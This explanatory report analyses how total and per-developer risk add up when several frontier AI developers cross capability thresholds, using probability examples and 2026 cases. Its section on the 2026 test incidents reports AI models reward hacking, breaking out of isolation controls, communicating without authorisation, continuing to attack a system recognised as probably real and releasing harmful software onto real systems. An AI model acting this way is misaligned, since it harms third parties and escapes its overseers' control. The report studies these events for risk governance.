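# Total risk and each developer's share when many AI firms cross the same capability line

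## What a capability line is and who has crossed one

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 most of them have published safety policies that set capability lines. A model reaches a line when it has a dangerous ability named in the policy, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and the company commits to applying stronger protections from that point. By 2026 more than one company had a model at or over such a line. Each can argue that its model adds little to the danger its rivals' models already create, since an attacker it turns away can go to another company. This is sometimes correct, but society faces the risk from all the models together, and the size of one company's share depends heavily on how one measures it.

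### How a line works

A capability threshold, or capability line, is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, detecting misuse, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model without the company's controls. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

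Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company adopts stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, distinguishes two tests within this process. The first is whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further protection. Only models that have such an ability need the second test, which is whether the risk that remains after safeguards is low enough to release the model or continue training it. A company may therefore sell a model that has crossed the line if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

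The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains defining the line by ability as a compromise between using risk and using training compute. A limit on the probability and severity of harm would address risk directly, but nobody can yet estimate those numbers reliably. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to check but tracks danger poorly. In biology, the Forum's member companies have converged on roughly one question: does the model significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have? For cyberattacks, companies typically ask whether a model could enable new kinds of attack that get past current defences, or sharply cut the expertise that a sophisticated operation takes.

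Some companies draw more than one line. OpenAI has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. A model is Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of opening a new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

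No single test shows whether a model has crossed a capability line, so developers weigh several kinds of evidence and make a judgement. They run benchmarks, ask biologists to try to get dangerous help from the model, and carry out uplift studies, in which non-experts attempt a task with and without the model. The tasks cover the steps where an attacker would get stuck, such as acquiring materials or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. As the Frontier Model Forum concedes, no one has fixed how much help counts as "significant", and good advice may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory. Ruling out a crossing can be just as hard. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that such conclusions rested on more subjective assessments than it would like.

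AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a package of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025. Separate classifier models scan inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also uses a bug bounty and offline monitoring to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the protections, and trains new classifiers on the ones it finds. More than 100 security controls protect the model weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing such a large file would be slow and easier to notice. Anthropic designed the package to prevent long chains of weapons-related help, not to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin.

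### Absolute, aggregate and marginal risk

Suppose an unskilled group has no chance of building a weapon without AI. If either Developer A's or Developer B's model were the only one on the market, the group would have a 4% chance. With both on the market, the chance is 5%, because the second model occasionally helps where the first one fails.

The *absolute risk* of a developer's models is all the risk they pose, without subtracting what others already pose. It is 4% for A and 4% for B. *Aggregate risk* is the risk to society from all developers' models together, here 5%. *Marginal risk* is the difference one model or developer makes to risk relative to a stated baseline, the world used for comparison. B adds one percentage point in a world that already has A's model, and A adds the same in a world that already has B's. The absolute risks sum to 8 percentage points and the marginal risks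 to 2, so neither sum equals the aggregate risk of 5%.

In traditional risk management, organisations estimate how much risk remains after safeguards and decide whether that amount is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI organisations now rely instead on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. They have a decent reason to do so, because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probability is highly uncertain, though the difficulty is then in choosing the baseline.

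### Two baselines for the same model

Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, including those of rivals.

Suppose 100 novices attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. Ten succeed with the tools of 2023, 40 with the best model a rival already sells, and 42 with a new model. The new model more than quadruples the pre-AI baseline of 10, which would give its developer good grounds to declare a crossing. But it adds only two successes to the post-AI baseline of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. If ten more releases follow, from any company, and each adds two successes to the best model before it, the count reaches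 62 without any developer having to report an increase of more than two.

Alaga and Chen are concerned that each model can look safe as an increment while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline applied. They recommend that developers state the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to bring aggregate risk down by the time it is unacceptably high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That claim is a little strong, because growth is exponential only if each release raises the risk by a constant percentage, and in the example above it is linear. But the objection to a post-AI baseline holds in either case, because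 such a baseline sets no limit on total risk.

The post-AI comparison is useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) maintains that releasing an openly downloadable model adds little if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum also lists drawbacks of a fixed baseline. It could handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, a comparison with 2023 would mix that effect with the model's. A company can use a post-AI baseline to estimate what withholding its model would change today, but it would be a mistake to treat that as an estimate of how dangerous a world with such models has become. A pre-AI baseline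 gives a better idea of that danger.

Pre-AI baselines are workable in practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts first estimate the risk of an attack without language models, from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimate what the models add. This approach fits loss of control over an AI system less well, since without the AI there is nothing to compare. Anthropic also uses a pre-AI comparison, aiming its ASL-3 protections at help beyond what was possible without large language models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons gives the comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

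### The record so far

The first entry is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required the higher standard. Its policy was to apply that standard unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the line, and it could not yet show this for Opus 4. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the lower ASL-2 standard. The earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not needed ASL-3 either, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

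Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessments, gives the 2026 verdict on Claude Mythos Preview as "likely crossed". This is second-hand, and "likely" is not confirmation, but it is a firmer finding than the earlier "not yet ruled out".

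OpenAI at first judged its models to be close to, but not at, the "High" level in biology. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that it rated o1-preview "medium" risk and described its deep research system, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology as a precaution, saying in the system card (the safety document that comes with a release) that it had no definitive evidence of a crossing. It did the same for cyber in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch at "High" in that field. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the "Critical" cyber level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level, which is the closest of its declarations to a confirmed crossing.

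Other developers' policies show where their lines are but do not list which models have crossed them. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for both biology and cyber. xAI relies on benchmark scores. Meta reserves its top level for a model that "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, a condition that would be hard for a second, equally capable model to meet. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues listed thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, and Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese developer among them. The other Chinese developers had no published line for their models to cross, however capable the models were. The absence of a declaration that a model has crossed a line is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

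### Why the lines only roughly match

The biology lines of six companies, in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum and METR collected during 2025, compare as follows.

| Developer | Who gets the help | What it lets them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
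| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft ("High") | Medium-skilled people; experts | Develop and deliver a known threat; for experts, a novel one | Current tools, including open-weight models |
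| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

The last column alone can determine whether a model has crossed a line. A model that gives novices a great deal of help would cross OpenAI's line, which uses a 2021 baseline, but might not cross Meta's if other frontier models already gave as much help. The other columns matter too. Following a complex workflow falls short of deploying a weapon, so a model may reach Meta's line well before Amazon's.

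Each company also runs its own tests and decides for itself what counts as "significant" or "material" help, so outsiders can check little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that external parties can verify. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group that convened experts on common risk tiers, concluded that companies sort risks in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which makes it hard to understand the overall risk or how each developer contributes to it.

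Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that they treated as having crossed a capability line for biology, but nobody can simply add up what they have declared. Each company might still be right that its own model changes little while the other's is available. This leaves open whether every firm's share of the risk can be small while the total is too large.

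## Risks that grow with every developer

A developer can cause some harms without an attacker or a rival's model being involved. It can lose control of its own system, let a model act on a stranger's network during a badly run test, or sell a chatbot that gives a sick person dangerous advice. These harms are no less likely because a rival already takes the same risk. Misuse can be different, because an attacker turned away by one company may find a substitutable model, one that works about as well, at another. But when each developer can cause the harm on its own, every additional developer adds to the total risk, and elementary probability is enough to calculate by how much.

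### The chance of at least one disaster

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a disaster in a given year, so that 1 − pᵢ is the probability that it gets through the year without one. Assume for now that the risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all n developers get through the year is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the probability of at least one disaster is whatever is left:

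P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The last developer to join changes the outcome only if everyone else has avoided disaster. It therefore adds its own pₙ multiplied by the probability that the others all get through:

Added by the last developer = pₙ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ₋₁)

With five developers at 2% a year each, the chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, and the total risk is 9.6%. With only four it would be 7.8%, so the fifth adds 1.8 percentage points. This is slightly less than the 2% it would pose alone, because in a few of the years in which it fails another developer fails too. (The order makes no difference here. The five are identical, so any of them can count as the last.)

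The result is quite different when each developer's model has a 50% chance of causing a disaster within the year. A second developer raises the total risk from 50% to 75%, a third to 87.5%, a fourth to 93.8% and a fifth to 96.9%. The fifth developer could truthfully say that it adds about 3.1 points to the world's risk, even though its own model is as dangerous as each of the others.

With five identical developers, the amount the last one adds to the total risk rises with the individual risk until it peaks at 8.2 percentage points, when each runs a 20% risk, and then falls. The last developer's addition therefore doesn't determine the total. If it is 3.1 points, each developer might run a 3.6% risk, for a total of about 17%, or a 50% risk, for a total of 97%.

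It also understates what the developers could achieve together. If one of the five at 50% halves its risk, the total falls by 1.6 percentage points. If all five do, it falls by 20.6 points to 76.3%, a drop far more than five times as large. At 2% each, one developer halving its risk lowers the total by 0.9 points, and all five doing so lowers it by 4.7, about five times as much.

A longer period has much the same effect as a higher annual risk. If five developers each ran a 2% annual risk for ten years, the total risk would reach 64%, and the last developer would account for about 8 percentage points of it. So a company can make its share look smaller relative to the total just by choosing a longer period.

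The formula treats a second disaster as adding no further harm. That is reasonable for a permanent loss of control over AI, since there may be little left to lose after the first. For accidents that can recur, the expected number is a better measure. If each of five developers has a 50% chance of one accident a year, the expected total is 2.5 accidents a year, and the fifth developer accounts for 0.5 of them. Its share is a fifth of the total however high the total is, which greatly weakens any claim that it adds little risk.

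Assuming that the risks are independent can also understate the total. Williams and colleagues observe that if two risky models each have a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, the second could double the probability (the formula gives 1.99%). They add that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than any one alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise warn that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound when many AI agents interact. Nobody has a good estimate of how much these interactions add to the risk. They push the total above the formula's result, as does any tendency of competition to make developers less careful.

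### A third of the total or a thirtieth

One argument against judging developers by marginal risk is that there are so few of them. Between three and ten companies work at the frontier, depending on how one counts, so each company's marginal risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. The example of five developers at 2% each fits this rule of thumb, since the total risk of 9.6% is about five times each developer's marginal risk of 1.8%.

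In one counterexample, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. The first one built determines the outcome, because a well-aligned system would prevent later misaligned ones. Each developer has a 10% chance of aligning its system well enough by then. The chance that at least one of the three builds a superintelligence is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Multiplying that by the 90% chance that the first system isn't aligned well enough gives an 89.3% chance of catastrophe. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total.

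The arithmetic is right and refutes the rule of thumb as a general claim, but it is a much weaker defence of the third developer. In this example, one developer alone creates a 72% risk, and a second adds 14.4 percentage points. The third adds little because the risk is already so high. The example also caps the total risk at 90%, since only the first superintelligence counts. If three developers could each cause a separate catastrophe with a probability of 72%, the total risk would be 97.8%.

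The rule of thumb needs two corrections. First, it works when the individual risks are small, but fails when they are so large that the harm is overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. If two AI systems escape and either would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. Second, the risks are not independent. Developers use similar technology, so if one company's system turns out to be unsafe, the others' systems are more likely to be unsafe too. Both corrections make the marginal share smaller than a third or a tenth of the total, but they don't make a high total acceptable.

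Biology laboratories illustrate how total risk can grow while each contributor's own risk stays the same. Suppose a poorly secured laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or 11% over a year. If a second laboratory opens with the same poor security, the combined risk over a year rises to 21%, although the first laboratory is no more likely to have a leak than before. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with a virus, whereas work with a novel pathogen would introduce new risks. This reasoning makes sense if the concern is whether anyone holds the virus at all, but not if the concern is leaks, because each additional laboratory adds another chance of one. Williams and colleagues also point out that strict regulation applies to these laboratories but not to frontier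 AI developers.

### Causes that several developers share

Correlation between developers' risks can lower the total considerably. Suppose that half of the 2% annual risk at each of the five developers comes from a single common fault, such as a flaw in a training method that all of them use. Each year there is then a 1% chance of disaster from the common fault and a 1% chance from a separate fault at each developer. The probability that none of these six faults causes a disaster is 0.99⁶, so the total risk is 5.9%. If the whole 2% comes from the common fault, the total is 2% and the last developer adds nothing to it.

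| Where each developer's 2% comes from | At least one developer fails | Last developer adds | All five fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 9.6% | 1.8 points | About 3 in a billion |
| Half from one common fault | 5.9% | 1.0 point | About 1% |
| One common fault only | 2.0% | 0 points | 2.0% |

The average number of failures is about the same in every row, roughly one developer failure in ten years. Correlation concentrates these failures in fewer years, with more developers failing in each. If a single failure would end everything, correlation helps because more years pass without one. But if society could cope with one failed system by relying on the other four, the bottom row may be the most dangerous of the three, even though it has the lowest figure for at least one failure.

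All five developers have the zero marginal share shown in that row, because removing any one of them leaves the total risk at 2%. Their shares therefore add up to zero, and a zero share doesn't mean that a developer has no responsibility for the risk. (The Shapley value, which averages what each developer adds over every order in which they could have joined, would give each of them 0.4 points.) Repairing the common fault removes the whole risk, so any developer that can help with the repair can help reduce the risk despite its zero marginal share.

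A common fault may be an event, such as a contractor's mistake, or a flaw in the technology itself. If the 2% stands for uncertainty about whether current methods can produce a controllable system at all, then one developer's success makes success very likely for the rest. In that case the risk doesn't build up over time as it did in the ten-year calculation, because the methods are either sound for every developer for the whole decade or unsound for all of them.

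Insurers can cover thousands of unrelated losses because only a few happen in any one year, but this doesn't work when the losses happen together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80% of business deployments depend on three model providers, and they recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at those providers. For the most extreme risks, including loss of control, they think ordinary insurance is inadequate and suggest catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers.

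When customers are concentrated on one popular model, a defect in it could hit thousands of businesses even if every rival's model works perfectly. A fault that several developers share is a separate risk, and with three large providers both can happen. Hammond and colleagues include homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of AI agents, and object that developers still build and test their systems in isolation. Testing one model at a time is unlikely to reveal a weakness that matters mainly because every model has it.

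### Harm that follows the number of users

Among ordinary harms to users, Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis", the worsening of a person's mental state through long conversations with a chatbot. These harms have become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. In a large population some of these harms are close to certain, so the expected number of harms is a more useful measure than the chance of at least one. It equals each developer's number of users multiplied by its rate of harm per user, summed over all developers.

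Suppose Developer A has 100 million users and one in a million suffers serious harm each year, for a total of 100 cases. Developer B then enters the market with 50 million users and the same rate of harm. If B's users are new to chatbots, the total rises to 150. If they all left A, it stays at 100, even though there are now two developers. If they all left A and B's product is three times as harmful, the total is 200, with 50 cases at A and 150 at B.

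In this calculation, cases rise when more people are exposed or when users move to a worse product. The number of developers has no effect of its own. Suppose all of A's former users return, so that it again has 100 million, and A relaxes its safeguards to match B's rate. Its cases rise from 100 to 300. B's poor record doesn't offset any of that increase, because the extra harm falls on A's own users. Williams and colleagues make this point against safety policies that let a company lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. For accidents of this kind, the total stays the same only if weaker safeguards don't expose more people to risky models, which is hard to believe at a company with many users.

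### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The causes overlap heavily, so these were not four independent failures, which would have been a sign of high individual risk.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its largest incident, which happened in July while OpenAI was testing models. The models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards to measure its abilities.

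OpenAI names reward hacking as one of the causes, meaning that a model obtains a high score in a way its developer did not intend. The agents also persisted with tasks that may have been impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted one another's goals. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. People also made mistakes. An OpenAI team had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not see the significance of that earlier activity.

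OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which a Claude model gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. All six runs involved the test environment of Irregular, a contractor that assesses the hacking abilities of several developers' models. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

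The same weakness affected three other developers. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given its models access to the public internet and that a model had exploited a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta was also affected, and according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. Google's case emerged last. Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026) dates Google's incidents to May and reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems, again in an Irregular test.

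Not all the incidents revealed by then had come from Irregular, although ITPro suggested they had. The exceptions were the Hugging Face breach and a group of cases at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access to make a test realistic, but had not explicitly told them how they could use it. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI reports that two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people and a real software project in a test with internet access.

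These three settings produced seven failures when counted by developer (four at Irregular, two at the institute and one inside OpenAI), or three when counted by setting. The formula for independent risks would treat all seven as separate draws, so it would overestimate how often at least one developer fails and badly underestimate how often several fail at once. Much of the common cause lay with outside testers that several developers used. Sharing a tester has benefits, such as comparable results, but an error in the tester's set-up can affect every client.

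It is less certain how narrow the shared cause was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain by chance. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of its three incidents. The open internet connection is the more likely shared cause, and Irregular itself attributes most of the problems to internet access controls. The Record also reports that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate across its clients.

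By Anthropic's figures, six of 141,006 runs had such an incident, or about one in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The formula applies to runs as well as developers, so at this rate a company would have an even chance of at least one incident after about 16,000 runs. This is only an illustration, because the runs were not alike and four of the six incidents came from the same scenario. But it explains how a failure that is very rare in any single run could happen at several companies within months.

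The models behaved differently once they had the open connection. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was probably attacking a real organisation but continued, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, reasoned that it was not, and released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model at Anthropic stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents. Still, the amount of harm depended partly on each developer's own model, even where a shared fault created the opportunity.

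Here too, how much one developer added depends on which harm is counted. Irregular writes that different models targeted the domain with the unlucky name, and that most frontier models found it easy to exploit. The harm to its owner was therefore at least partly overdetermined, since if one company had withdrawn its model from the tests, another's might still have got in. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software, however, added to the total regardless of what other developers' models were doing.

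Disclosure dates are a poor guide to when the failures happened. Anthropic's first incidents happened in April and Google's in May, but neither company reported them until after OpenAI's announcement in July, so for most of that summer a developer's silence was no evidence that its tests had gone well. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations its incidents affected, and neither had noticed anything. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular informed the labs in late July, about seven weeks before Google's disclosure in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

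None of this gives a value of pᵢ for a catastrophic loss of control. The reported damage was limited, and most of it came from models that mistook real systems for part of an exercise. The Hugging Face incident is the most relevant to loss of control because the models broke through their isolation instead of using a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Of all the incidents, it has the most independent immediate cause, but its deeper cause, reward hacking, may be shared across developers. OpenAI acknowledges that reward hacking occurs in current frontier models generally, and it expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

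## Misuse when one weakly guarded model is enough

A developer's claim to add little risk is strongest when the danger comes from an attacker who can choose among models. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it. If several companies offer similarly capable models, the attacker will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, and stricter safeguards elsewhere will make no difference. Unlike the risk of accidents, this risk depends on the least guarded capable model, not on the number of companies.

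### Five models and nine percentage points

Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year when every capable model has working safeguards, and 10% when at least one has none. Unguarded models then add 9 percentage points to the annual risk. Suppose also that five companies each sell an unguarded model, the models are perfect substitutes, and every misuser knows about all five.

If one company withdraws its model or adds perfect safeguards, misusers switch to the other four companies' models and the chance of an attack stays at 10%. The company's *last-in share*, the risk it adds when the other four models already exist, is therefore zero. Its *first-in share*, the risk it would add if none of the others existed, is 9 percentage points. The company that arrived first added all 9 points, and the four that followed added nothing.

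The Shapley value lies between the two. It averages the points a company adds over every order in which the five companies could have arrived. There are 120 such orders, and in each one the first company adds 9 points and the rest add zero. Each company comes first in 24 of them, so its average is 24 × 9 / 120, or 1.8 points, and the five shares add up to 9.

Each of the five companies can truthfully say that its model adds no risk as long as the other four models stay as they are. The risk is overdetermined, since any one of the models is enough to produce all of it, so these last-in shares sum to zero even though the total is 9. The shares can't describe what would happen if the companies acted together. First-in shares, which treat each model as if it were the only one, overstate the total and sum to 45.

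The right measure depends on what one wants to know. A company that can't influence its rivals and wants to know what its own safeguards would change today should use the last-in share. The first-in share is a better measure of the danger of the model in itself. In this example, it equals both the model's absolute risk and its marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a total, such as the cost of a joint safety programme, among the companies behind it. It doesn't predict what a company can achieve alone, since no company here could lower the chance of an attack by 1.8 points. A government considering one rule for all five companies needs only the total, because the rule would remove all 9 points.

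A company's last-in share can also change when its own model does not. If the other four companies add perfect safeguards, the fifth company's share rises from zero to 9 points. Four companies could spend heavily on safeguards without reducing the risk, and the fifth would then achieve the whole reduction by spending the same amount.

### Unequal and imperfect safeguards

Most real safeguards are partial. Suppose that companies A, B and C have good safeguards, so that attackers using any of their models would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 3 percentage points. D's safeguards are weaker and would allow an increase of 6 points, and E has none and would allow 9. If attackers know this, they all choose E's model, and the total increase is 9 points.

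Company A could now make its safeguards perfect without changing the total. E can reduce it, but only by 3 points, because attackers move to D once E's safeguards are better than D's. To bring the total down to 3, both D and E have to improve. The Shapley value divides each part of the total equally among the companies that allow it. All five allow the first 3 points, so each gets 0.6. Only D and E allow the next 3, so each gets another 1.5, and E alone allows the last 3. The shares are therefore 0.6 points each for A, B and C, 2.1 for D and 5.1 for E, or 9 in total. A careful company with a last-in share of zero still has a positive Shapley share, but it is less than an eighth of E's.

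The number of companies matters again when all of them have good but imperfect safeguards. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90% of misusers. If misusers can try all five models, and failing with one doesn't make success with the next less likely, then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, will eventually get help. That is 3.7 of the 9 points, compared with 0.9 points if there were only one model, and the fifth company accounts for about 0.6 of the 3.7. If the same methods either work on every model or fail on every model, 10% get through no matter how many companies there are. The truth is probably in between, since companies' safeguards are similar but not identical. A company with a good record of refusing misusers therefore can't assume that its share is zero unless a rival's record is clearly worse.

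### When some misusers stay where they are

It also depends on all misusers switching. Suppose 20% of misusers stay with the model they already use, out of habit or ignorance or because they have paid for a subscription, and are evenly split among the five providers. Then 4% of all misusers stay with each provider. If the added chance of an attack is proportional to the number of misusers who get help, one company's safeguards remove 4% of 9 points, or 0.36 points. Safeguards at all five companies remove the full 9 points, 25 times as much.

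| Companies with perfect safeguards | Added risk if every misuser switches | Added risk if 20% stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 9 points |
| One | 9 points | 8.64 points |
| Two | 9 points | 8.28 points |
| Three | 9 points | 7.92 points |
| Four | 9 points | 7.56 points |
| Five | 0 points | 0 points |

In the right-hand column, each of the first four companies reduces the risk slightly, and the last one still removes most of it. Although a share of 0.36 points is small next to a total of 9, it amounts to 360 expected deaths a year if an attack would kill 100,000 people on average. Few companies would call a product defect that caused that many deaths negligible.

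Assuming an even split also understates the largest provider's share. If half of the misusers who don't switch providers are its customers, its safeguards alone remove 0.9 points. The claim that a developer's share is small is therefore weakest for the best-known companies, whose products people try first.

### GovAI's three conditions

Williams and colleagues wrote their policy brief at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in London. They name three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, assuming that the two models are equally capable. They don't claim that the list is complete.

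The claim requires misusers to be *aware* of the rival's weakly guarded model. Williams and colleagues rate this "questionable", because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. Their example is a terrorist who wants to develop a biological weapon and uses a well-known model without realising that a less famous one would be more helpful. If the well-known company relaxes its safeguards, it helps someone who would otherwise have failed. This objection probably applies more to novices than to skilled attackers, who follow published test results and one another's advice. Most companies' biology lines are about people with little expertise, so the objection weakens the claim for those lines.

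*Switching* must also be easy. Williams and colleagues again call this condition "questionable", though they think switching is probably easy in most cases. The exceptions include models that need a lot of computing power or are hard to integrate with other software. Moving from a closed model, which runs on the company's own servers, to one that users download and run themselves can be particularly hard. If the closed model's developer relaxed its safeguards, a misuser who found that move too difficult might keep using the closed model.

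The last condition is that the models have *no complementarities*, which Williams and colleagues consider "unlikely" to hold. Two models with different strengths can help someone misusing them more than either would alone, so a second weakly guarded model may add risk even when the first is available.

Despite these verdicts, a company's share may still be small. If most misusers know about the alternatives and can switch easily, its safeguards may remove only a few per cent of the total, much as in the 20% example. But the company needs evidence on each condition before it can go from "a rival is less careful" to "we add nothing".

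The starting point is also hard to establish. Williams and colleagues explain that a company could overestimate a rival's model if it relies on the rival's own publicity, which may exaggerate performance or use tests that aren't comparable. It could also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because companies keep some of them confidential and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal them all. Both mistakes make the company's own share look smaller than it is. Commercial pressure is likely to encourage such underestimates, since safeguards cost money.

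### How far open-weight models are behind

The claim is much easier to check when the rival's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. Researchers can test such a model directly and don't have to guess how strong its safeguards are, because users can remove them. The developer can't ban users, monitor them or withdraw their copies. If one of the five unguarded models in the example were open-weight, the other four companies could never bring the chance of an attack back to 1%, even if they all cooperated.

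How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

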